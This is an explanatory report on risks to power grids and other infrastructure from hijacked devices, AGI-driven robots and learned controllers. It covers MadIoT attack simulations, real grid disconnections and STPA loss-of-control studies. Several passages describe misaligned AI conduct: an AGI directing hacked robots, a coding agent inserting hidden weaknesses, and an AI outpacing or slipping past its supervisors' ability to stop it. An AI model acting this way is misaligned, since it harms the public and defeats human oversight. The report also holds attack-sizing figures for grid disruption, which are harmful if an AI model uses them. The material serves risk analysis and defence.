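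In this case one wrong permission on a server gave access that would otherwise have taken thousands of separate break-ins. The security company Bitdefender found several serious flaws in other central services, the platforms that Solarman and Deye run for managing solar plants. Its *60 Hurts per Second* puts the capacity connected to these platforms at 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar output. An intruder could have reached at most that much, and nobody is known to have taken control of it.

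An intruder may be able to use stolen credentials instead of exploiting a flaw. Lichtenberg cites a survey by Thales, a company that sells security products, in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a method used against their management systems. Manufacturers, and potentially their employees, can already have this kind of access to customers' homes, according to TechSpot. An AI agent with stolen credentials would have the same access as the employee they belonged to, and could send commands to thousands of devices without a break.

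### "A software update away"

Vermeer and colleagues draw on several of these routes to argue that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They count driverless cars, drones, and household and business machines as robots, and expect their numbers to rise sharply. All of these machines contain software that someone could hack. The authors worry most about what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, arrived while such machines were everywhere.

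AGI could help an attacker break into more robots and direct them all at once. It could also run inside the robots, so that the attacker would only have to give a general order and each machine would work out how to carry it out. The attacker might be a criminal, a terrorist group, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI. The most dangerous robot would arguably be one that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model. Such a robot would be useful in almost any job and so could do almost any kind of harm, while a hacked Roomba could do far less.

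Their remedies therefore begin with giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A cleaning robot might have limited speed, and a robot that doesn't need to grasp things would have no hands. Designers would make the robot move to a safe place when it malfunctions, and security rules would protect it from tampering. Two further proposals are to use narrower AI instead of AGI in the software that controls mobile robots, and to allow updates only while a robot is parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. A secure wireless channel would let authorised people steer a hijacked robot away from danger.

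Some of these measures would work better against outsiders than against the manufacturer. Updating by cable would make it harder to hijack a robot on the move, but the charging station would still deliver a harmful update that the manufacturer had approved. The emergency channel would give intruders a new target, since whoever controlled it could steer the robots. The paper offers these rules as examples and says that using them would require careful study of the trade-offs.

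They think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly, so they do not want a general ban. They would allow robot vacuums in most homes and offices but keep them out of military command centres, and they would ban civilian sales of armed, general-purpose robots that run on AGI. Wider bans would be costly and hard to enforce, because inspectors could not check every machine and a company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. They want governments to act now, while designs and standards are cheap to change.

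The DJI and inverter cases support this argument's claim about central control, since manufacturers already have connections through which one party can reach thousands of machines. The claim about AGI-driven robots is a forecast. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and that robots with general abilities still face many technical problems. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, is more doubtful, and Lichtenberg quotes his prediction that today's humanoid robots will never learn to be dexterous. If Brooks is right, an attacker would have to use more specialised machines, such as cars and large drones, which can kill people without dexterity.

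## What could coordinated control of many devices do to essential services?

Anyone who could command enough devices at once could disturb a power grid without breaking into a power station. Grid operators forecast demand roughly from what customers used on similar days in the past, and a million appliances switching on together would immediately push demand above the forecast. Researchers disagree about whether this would cause a national blackout or a limited power cut. Coordinated commands could also disrupt water, telephone and rail networks, but the grid is the best case to examine first because the others all need electricity.

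### Frequency and inertia

Grids can store only a small share of the electricity they carry, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use at each moment. Most large power stations generate power with heavy rotating machines that turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.

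When customers suddenly use more power than the generators are producing, the difference comes from energy stored in the rotating machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A sudden drop in use speeds them up and raises the frequency. *Inertia* is the machines' resistance to a change in speed. It gives other equipment time to respond, but it can't correct an imbalance itself. Solar panels and batteries have no rotating mass, so a grid that relies on them heavily tends to have less inertia.

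Automatic controls respond in stages. Within seconds, generators with spare capacity raise their output to stop the frequency from falling. Over the next few minutes, slower controls bring in more generation and return the frequency to normal. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers, a step called under-frequency load shedding. Operators choose the blocks in advance and leave out places such as hospitals.

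Load shedding exists mainly to protect the generators. Running too far from the normal frequency can damage them, so they disconnect automatically, and each disconnection worsens the power shortage. In Europe, a blackout is hard to avoid once the frequency drops below 47.5 Hz or rises above 51.5 Hz.

### A worked example

A short formula gives the speed at which the frequency starts to change after a sudden imbalance:

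df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- *df/dt* is the initial rate of change of frequency, in Hz per second.
- *f0* is the normal frequency, in Hz.
- *ΔP* is the sudden gap between generation and demand, in gigawatts (GW). The frequency falls if demand is the larger and rises if generation is.
- *H* is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the time for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full rated output.
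- *S* is the total rating of the generators that are running, in GW.

The machines store *H* × *S* of energy at normal speed. This energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed gives up about 2% of its energy, hence the 2 in the formula.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 30 GW of generation running, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and demand jumps by 1.5 GW. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. At that rate, it would reach 47.5 Hz in eight seconds if nothing responded. An attacker could create this jump by switching on 750,000 devices of 2 kilowatts (kW) each, the rating that *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes for a commercial air conditioner.

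The formula describes only the first instant. Generators begin to respond within seconds, and many motors use less power as the frequency drops, so the fall slows. If generators start disconnecting, *S* shrinks and the fall speeds up. The formula also treats the whole grid as one machine with one frequency, so it can't show whether a particular line overloads, whether voltages stay within limits or whether two regions drift apart in frequency.

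It also assumes that all 750,000 devices change at once. A device that is already running can't be switched on, and some large air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, and by then the generators have begun to compensate. Water heaters respond much faster.

The size of the grid matters just as much. With 300 GW of generation running and the same inertia constant, the same 1.5 GW would change the frequency by only 0.03 Hz per second. Christoph Podewils's figure for a major disruption, 10 GW of solar inverters, would change it by about 0.2 Hz per second.

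### Could hijacked appliances black out a country?

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, named this threat MadIoT, for manipulation of demand via the Internet of Things. They simulated what an attacker could do to a grid, assuming the attacker had already taken over many high-wattage appliances. They estimated that smart thermostats in North America could control about 35 GW of air conditioning in 2018, assuming two air conditioners per thermostat. That equals 7% of peak winter demand in the United States, but an attacker would need to control every smart thermostat on the continent to reach it.

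The first simulation tested how a jump in demand affects frequency, using a very simple model of the western North American grid with nine connection points and 315 megawatts (MW) of demand. When demand jumped by 30%, every generator disconnected and the grid shut down in less than ten seconds. To cause that jump, an attacker would need 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each, or 18,000 electric water heaters. With somewhat smaller jumps, the grid could survive or fail depending on its inertia that day.

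The second simulation used a detailed model of the Polish grid to look for overloaded lines. Electricity spreads over the lines according to their physical properties, so operators don't choose a path for each unit. If a line carries too much and disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload. In the model of the 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand lost power. The attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise.

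An attacker might be able to cause an outage without raising total demand. Soltan and colleagues caused an 85% outage in the same model by raising demand slightly in some places and reducing it in others. The changes added up to the consumption of only 80,000 air conditioners. But in the model of the 2004 grid, one line failed and no customers lost power after a 1% rise in demand. More of that grid's lines had spare capacity, which may explain the difference.

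A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, simulated the same kind of attack and got much milder results. They modelled a real North American regional grid, which they agreed not to name, with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82 GW of demand. Their program alternated between calculating the frequency over the first seconds and calculating the resulting line flows and voltages. It also included the timing of the equipment that protects generators and lines.

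| Simulated grid | Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed (1 kW each) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues: nine-point model | 30% rise | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues: Poland, 2008 | 1% rise | 210,000 | 263 lines fail; 86% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues: Poland, 2004 | 10% rise | About 1.8 million | 11 lines fail; 46% of demand loses power |
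| Huang and colleagues: regional grid | 1% rise | 822,000 | Frequency dips to 59.875 Hz; nobody loses power |
| Huang and colleagues: regional grid | 10% rise | 8.2 million | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues: regional grid | 30% rise | About 24 million | Load shedding cuts off 25% of demand; regions run at different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues: regional grid | 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency then recovers |

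Much of the disagreement comes from load shedding, which the earlier frequency simulation left out. Huang and colleagues showed this by raising demand by 15% in the same nine-point model. Every generator disconnected when the model had no load shedding. When it was included, relays cut off 5% of demand when the frequency reached 59.3 Hz and another 10% at 58.9 Hz. The frequency then recovered, and all the generators stayed on.

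The two teams also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line from their model as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. Real relays disconnect a line after a delay, which is longer when the overload is small. An overloaded line heats up and sags, which is dangerous if it touches a tree, but operators may load a line beyond its rated capacity in an emergency.

Huang and colleagues were most sceptical about the Polish result. Operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any one component, such as a large power station. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve to cover the loss of two nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 MW. They argued that if a 1% rise in demand could cause the Polish model to fail, the model probably did not meet the rule.

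Soltan and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. Losing a power station and gaining the same amount of demand leave the grid equally short of power, but they load the lines differently, so a grid that can handle the loss of a station may not be ready for the extra demand. Huang and colleagues accepted that the flows would differ but doubted that 1% would matter. Soltan and colleagues also acknowledged that their cascades might be the worst case, because they had not fully modelled the controls that limit damage after a first failure.

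For a well-run grid, the 2019 results are the better guide, since they come from a larger model with realistic protections. They are still not very comforting, because cutting off 5% of demand on that grid would leave customers who use more than 4 GW without power. Other researchers can't check the model, because the grid's identity and layout are confidential. The simulations also assumed that every protective device worked as intended and that the attacker's appliances were spread evenly across the region.

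In one test, the attack raised demand by 10% and then cut it by about twice as much, and the frequency settled near 61.7 Hz. Generators in the model would disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz, or after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz. The attack therefore fell just short of tripping them immediately, but they might have disconnected after 30 seconds unless something brought the frequency down.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) questioned the reassuring result. The attackers in the earlier simulations needed no detailed knowledge of the grid, but the 2022 study found that an intelligent attacker who knew about the grid and its current state could launch more sophisticated attacks than the existing protections had been thought to stop. This fits with the Polish simulations, in which small changes did great damage when the lines were already heavily loaded. An AI system that could both read grid data and command appliances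 would be in a similar position to this attacker.

The number of devices required is still a major obstacle to attacking a grid. The Mirai botnet, used in the webcam attack of October 2016, grew to about 600,000 devices, and that attack could use devices anywhere in the world. An attack on a grid needs high-wattage devices connected to that grid, and Huang and colleagues' 10% case needs more than eight million of them. A manufacturer or the operator of a virtual power plant would not have to hijack its devices, but few companies could control that much demand in a single region.

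Defenders can also make these attacks less likely to succeed. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) treats the attack as a contest in which the attacker tries to control more demand while defenders patch software and change passwords. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes running generators at settings that leave enough spare capacity on the lines for a sudden change in demand. Route Fifty (2019) reported that, on a test grid modelled on New England, such precautions raised operating costs by about 6% and protected against a 9% rise in demand. It also cited a US official who thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but could become more likely.

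### Virginia, July 2024

In both the loss of data-centre demand in Virginia in 2024 and the Iberian blackout of 2025, many separate machines disconnected within seconds of one another. AI did not cause either event, but they are useful comparisons because machines might disconnect in the same way if someone commanded them to.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, but the fault was still there, so each attempt made the voltage in the area drop again. The voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres with about 1,500 MW of demand switched from the grid to backup power, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of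 the continent's large grids.

The data centres' own equipment, not the utility, had disconnected this demand. Data centres use batteries to keep their computers running through short disturbances, and many also have controls that count the disturbances. Typically, if the voltage drops three times within a minute, the controls switch the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

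Each site's controls worked as intended to protect the computers. But many sites used the same rule, and the line's repeated attempts to reconnect happened to trigger it at all of them at once. Nobody had planned for this combination, because operators prepare mainly for a sudden loss of generation rather than of demand.

The effect on the grid was small. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators had to lower the voltage. The 1,500 MW change was the same size as the jump in the worked example, but Virginia is part of the Eastern Interconnection, which has several hundred GW of demand and could absorb the change much more easily.

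Two years later, on 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia responded to another line fault by disconnecting about 3,800 MW of demand, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. The first group to disconnect, with 2,970 MW of demand, raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes without serious harm to the grid, but the second wave is a warning that one group of automatic disconnections can set off another.

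### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 a chain of disconnections of this kind brought down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report, which found that a combination of weaknesses caused the blackout, rather than any single one. Most of them involved voltage control.

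Grids control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules at the time required. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose at a time when it needed to be held down.

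In the half hour before the blackout, power twice swung back and forth across the European grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised voltages in Spain. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb again. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and some small wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

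Larger disconnections soon followed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) records the loss of 355 MW of generation near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. The generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, but each loss also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the Spanish and Portuguese grids were collapsing.

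Several other weaknesses made the cascade worse. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that level, which left no margin between normal operation and disconnection. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted. Conventional power stations often did less to control the voltage than they should have under the rules. Spain also had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect it by hand and ran out of time.

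Rooftop solar systems also contributed. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed small systems disconnecting as the voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems. Each inverter reacted only to the voltage at its own connection, but together they added to the shortage. A manufacturer that changed the disconnection settings in all its inverters could therefore make a grid more or less fragile without sending a command to switch off.

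Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but Power Magazine reports that it couldn't stop the collapse because it was built to correct low frequency, not high voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, as the loss of the data centres did in Virginia. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. These findings are a serious caveat to Huang and colleagues' results, which relied on load shedding and correctly set protective equipment.

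Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said after an earlier stage of the investigation that nothing pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. He also said that Spain's growing reliance on renewable energy had played no role. The final report is consistent with this if he was referring to the amount of renewable energy, but the way the plants controlled their reactive power clearly mattered.

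In the blackout, only about 80 seconds passed between the start of the final rise in voltage and the separation from France, so people would have little time to intervene in an attack. We can't tell from the blackout how many devices an attacker would need, because the grid's voltages were already high and unstable when it began.

### When networks depend on one another

The Iberian blackout also disrupted trains, traffic lights and telephones. Voice links failed at local electricity distributors and power stations, which slowed the restart of the grid. Because communications need power and the grid needs communications, a failure could in principle pass back and forth between the two until both collapse.

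*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents a mathematical model of this process. Its example is the 2003 Italian blackout, in which the loss of power stations disabled parts of the communications network, causing more power stations to fail. The model has two networks, such as a grid and a communications system. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other.

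The cascade begins when some nodes in the first network fail at random, causing their partners in the second network to fail too. This breaks the second network into pieces, and in the model, every node outside the largest piece also fails. The partners of those nodes in the first network then fail, breaking that network into smaller pieces. The process repeats until no more nodes fail, either because the surviving parts of both networks match or because nothing is left.

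In the model, a single network with random links keeps a large connected piece if more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure, where *k* is the average number of links per node. For two interdependent networks, more than about 2.46/*k* must survive. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before no large connected piece remains, but the pair can lose only about 39%.

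The pair also collapses more suddenly. As a single network approaches its limit, its largest piece shrinks gradually to nothing. In the interdependent pair with four links per node, about 31% of the nodes are still working together just before the limit, and a slightly larger initial failure destroys them all. An operator would therefore get much less warning with the pair.

On its own, a network in which a few hubs have far more links than other nodes copes well with random failures, because they rarely hit a hub. But in the model's interdependent pair of networks, the hubs become a weakness, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

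These results depend on assumptions that real services only partly meet. A telephone exchange with batteries can keep working without the grid for at least some hours, and a power station may be able to run for a while without a data link. If enough nodes can manage without their partners, the collapse in the model becomes gradual instead of sudden. In Iberia, the voice systems of the main grid operators kept working throughout.

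The model also leaves out electricity itself. It treats a node as working if it belongs to the largest connected piece of the network. But a small part of a real grid can keep running on its own if it has generators, and a fully connected grid can fail because its voltage is too high. Real networks also contain equipment that deliberately disconnects one part from another. When the lines to France disconnected, Spain and Portugal lost their outside support, but the rest of Europe kept its power.

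However, because the model assumes random failures, it may understate the harm from deliberate attacks. A single system that could command equipment in both networks could disable backup power at communications sites and disturb the grid at the same time, without relying on one failure to cause the next. It would need access to far more than household appliances to do this. The harm would still depend heavily on how long the power stayed off, since many hospitals, water works and telephone networks can run on batteries and generators for a few hours but not a week.

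## How can AI controllers cause large accidents that nobody intends?

An AI controller can cause a large accident even if nobody attacks it and it pursues no goal of its own. It may send a command that is right in most situations but wrong in the current one. If copies of it run at many sites, one flaw can affect them all. Controllers that each work properly can also cause damage together, as generators' protective settings did in Spain and Portugal.

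### Commands that become unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying commands that could be dangerous. Many safety methods focus on parts that might break, but STPA can also find accidents in which every part works. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a ruined plant, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, they work out when it would be unsafe and why a controller might get it wrong.

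Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe four kinds of unsafe control action, using the automatic brake on an aircraft as an example:

- The controller does not give a needed command: the brake stays off after landing.
- It gives a harmful command: the brake comes on during a normal take-off.
- It gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the brake comes on too late after touchdown.
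- It holds a command for too long or stops too soon: the brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Braking is necessary on landing but dangerous on take-off, so to make the controller safe, engineers have to check that it can tell the two situations apart, not just list commands it must never send.

An Airbus A320 crashed at Warsaw in 1993 because its software could not reliably detect that it had landed. Thomas (2018) explains that the software checked for signs of a landing, including a weight of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds and the reverse thrusters did not work for 9, and two people died. The software worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold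 to 2 tons.

### How a learned controller gets it wrong

Airbus engineers could find the faulty threshold and change it, but a learned controller may have no single faulty rule to correct, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusted together. Each hypothetical example below pairs one cause with one kind of unsafe command, though any of the causes could produce any of the four kinds.

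An AI controller can issue harmful commands if its objective is badly specified. Suppose a chiller controller's reward penalizes electricity use but not wear. The controller might switch a chiller off and on dozens of times a day to save a little power, until the compressor fails. Any limit the team forgets to specify can cause the same kind of problem.

A controller can fail to give a needed command when conditions differ from those in its training. One trained in mild summers might not start a spare chiller when a heatwave coincides with a breakdown, because its predictions are unreliable for a combination absent from its training. A controller might also have learned the wrong rule from familiar conditions. If an office was always empty at weekends during training, the controller may have learned to cut cooling at weekends rather than whenever the building is empty. Nobody would notice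 the mistake until the city used the building as a heat shelter one weekend. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, call this problem goal misgeneralisation.

False sensor data can cause a controller to send a correct command at the wrong time. If sludge slows a water tank's level sensor so that its readings lag by an hour, the controller will start the refill pump an hour late. A learned controller can also mask a fault by adapting to it, as Luo and colleagues' controller did with its misreading sensor. Operators who see normal results have little reason to inspect the sensor.

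An operator who trusts the controller too much can let a command last too long. Suppose the controller is meant to reduce cooling to a server room for ten minutes while electricity is expensive, but fails to restore it. The operator sees the temperature rising but waits, because the controller has been right for months. Psychologists call this automation bias. Thapa and colleagues argue that language models make it harder to judge how far to trust a system, partly because their output is persuasive. They describe an assistant at a grid operator that recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action after someone tampers with a document it uses. An engineer short of time accepts the advice because it looks like standard procedure. A document that is merely outdated could have the same effect.

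### Losing control of the controller

STPA applies to people as well as machines, so researchers have begun to use it to study how people could lose control of AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) allows a controller in the diagram to be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Its test case was an AI coding agent that could insert hidden weaknesses into its developer's software and so expose sensitive information.

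*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats the human supervisor as the controller and the AI as part of the process under control. Its table lists ways supervision could fail and the AI characteristics that might cause each failure. The supervisor may overestimate the AI and use it for a job beyond its abilities, or underestimate it and apply safeguards meant for a weaker system. The AI may act faster than the supervisor can respond, so the supervisor must predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it. An organisation may also recognise that it should switch the AI off but refuse because it has come to depend on the AI. A water company might do this if it no longer had enough staff to run its pumps by hand.

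The table does not cover automated controllers that contain AI, or harmful interactions between AI systems in different organisations. It therefore applies to people supervising a chiller controller but not to the commands that controller sends to the chillers. An engineer would have to analyse both control loops. The four kinds of unsafe action also apply to the supervisor's stop button. For example, stopping the AI could be harmful if nobody is ready to take over the plant.

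A stop command can also come too late, which is one of the main findings of *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. In two of the scenarios, the delay occurs even though no component has failed. In one, staff recognise that they need to stop the agent, but approval takes too long. In the other, the warning sits in a queue.

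Analysts use another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for accidents that build up from ordinary variations in how people work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to show how several safeguards could weaken together. Over months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision could be reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. A problem that gets past one safeguard is then more likely to get past the rest. A new version of the AI model could also weaken the monitoring overnight if the company had tuned it to the old version.

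These studies identify ways control can fail but do not estimate how likely each failure is. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and said that other analysts could plausibly find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their framework is better than the alternatives or that it would work for an AI far more capable than people.

### One flaw at a thousand sites

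The size of an accident depends on whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 plants use learned controllers, and each controller has a 1% probability of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten plants fail in an average year, at different times and places. The probability of more than 30 failures in a year is less than one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each controller's failure probability comes from a shared cause, such as a bad update, that makes every controller fail at once. Each plant's probability of failure is still about 0.01, with 0.009 from its own causes and 0.001 from the shared one. The expected number of failures is also still about ten (1,000 × 0.009 + 1,000 × 0.001), but there is now a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shared cause makes all 1,000 controllers fail together.

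| | All failures independent | One-tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 10 | About 10 |
| Average in years without the shared failure | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a given year | Effectively zero | 0.1% |
| Chance that this happens within 20 years | Effectively zero | About 2% |

A regulator counting failures would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because random yearly variation is larger than the difference between nine and ten failures. Several years without a shared failure are therefore weak evidence that one won't happen. With 10,000 plants, the chance of a shared failure would still be 0.1% a year, but ten times as many plants would fail.

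Scattered failures are also easier to repair than simultaneous ones. When ten plants fail at different times over a year, their owners can borrow crews and spare parts from neighbours, but they can't if every neighbour has the same problem. If the plants use a lot of electricity, a simultaneous shutdown could disturb the grid's frequency.

The one-tenth share is an assumption. It could be too low for copies of one model, which share all their trained behaviour, or too high if the plants differ or local checks block the bad commands.

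The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs on its customers' computers and receives regular updates. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields, but the update of 19 July supplied 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside its proper limits, and the computers crashed.

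Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Airlines halted services, and healthcare organisations and government agencies were disrupted, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors to come back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

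An ordinary programming error caused this failure, not a decision by a learned system. Earlier updates of the same type had worked as expected, which fits the warning about quiet years. A flawed learned controller could be harder to notice than a crashed computer because it might keep running and sending commands that look normal. Its owner might also have to replace machinery, while CrowdStrike's customers mostly had to restore software.

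### Controllers that work but interact badly

Smart thermostats could create a surge in electricity demand even when every device works correctly. Suppose a million homes have 4-kilowatt electric heaters that each need 30 minutes to warm the house in the morning. If families choose start times spread evenly over two hours, about a quarter of the heaters run at any moment, using about 1 gigawatt. If everyone keeps the manufacturer's default start time of 6 a.m., all the heaters run at once and use 4 gigawatts. The homes use the same total energy in both cases. Thermostats that learn their own schedules could also start at the same time without a shared default, for instance if they all learned to start when the same cheap tariff begins.

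Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

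A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute, and the cars normally send 10 requests a minute. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 requests a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Human checks that work when a few cars need help can therefore fail when one event affects the whole fleet.

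Some of the taxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car separately. Waymo paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over. It also began sending the whole fleet an update with more information about power cuts, so that the cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

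On a power grid, the interacting controllers may belong to competing companies. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen as more of those companies adopt AI. They adapted an earlier game-theory model with two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, choose how much demand to take on. Generators want low costs and aggregators want revenue, but the model also heavily penalizes every player if total supply and demand do not match. The score for the whole grid is the total benefits minus the costs and the penalty.

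In each round, the model picks one player at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The player usually picks a good option, but can make a mistake. Its probability of choosing option *a* is:

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

Here *u(a)* is the player's payoff from option *a* if nobody else changes their choice, and the sum covers every option *b* the player considers. *T* sets how strongly the player favours better options, so a high *T* makes mistakes rare.

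The team tested four possible advantages of AI, one at a time. In the first test, players with AI could consider every option, while the others considered only options close to their current choice. The other three were more frequent turns, half the chance of a network fault, and a higher *T*. Between one and twelve players of each type had AI, and the team ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

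Only the wider choice of options caused problems. When few players had AI, the grid's score climbed towards its best value and mostly stayed there. As more players had AI, the score climbed faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse score. Recovery was rare, and in the team's test of the original model, no run that had settled at the worse score recovered.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the mistakes. A player that can make any change will occasionally make a very large one that harms the grid. The next player may be unable to correct it, or may make another mistake. Players without AI could make only small changes, so others could easily compensate for their errors. When the team restricted players with AI to small changes too, the score became stable, but it settled well below the best value.

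This is weak evidence about real grids, and the authors warn that it concerns a single algorithm and has had no formal peer review. They only partly reproduced the original model's results. Their runs fell from a high score that did not appear in those results, so the fall may come partly from their own version of the model. The model also has no power lines that can overload, so a low score does not represent a blackout. "AI" in the simulation means a wider choice of options, not a trained system. The result does support the narrower point that letting many independent controllers make large changes can be risky even if each one usually chooses well.

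Other evidence on interaction is also limited. Of the 226 sources in Thapa and colleagues' review, 157 dealt with new abilities for attack and defence, but only 23 with failures spreading between systems. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often such failures happen. Thapa and colleagues suggest that AI systems meant to protect equipment could make a disturbance worse if they reacted to one another, and that software could spread a failure faster than operators can respond. They acknowledge that such failures are hard to observe and confirm.

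### Are such accidents inevitable?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He identified two properties that are dangerous in combination. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

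He also doubted that engineers could solve the problem by adding safety devices, since each device makes the system more complex. NASA once flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the second to protect against errors in the first. Every software problem in the tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

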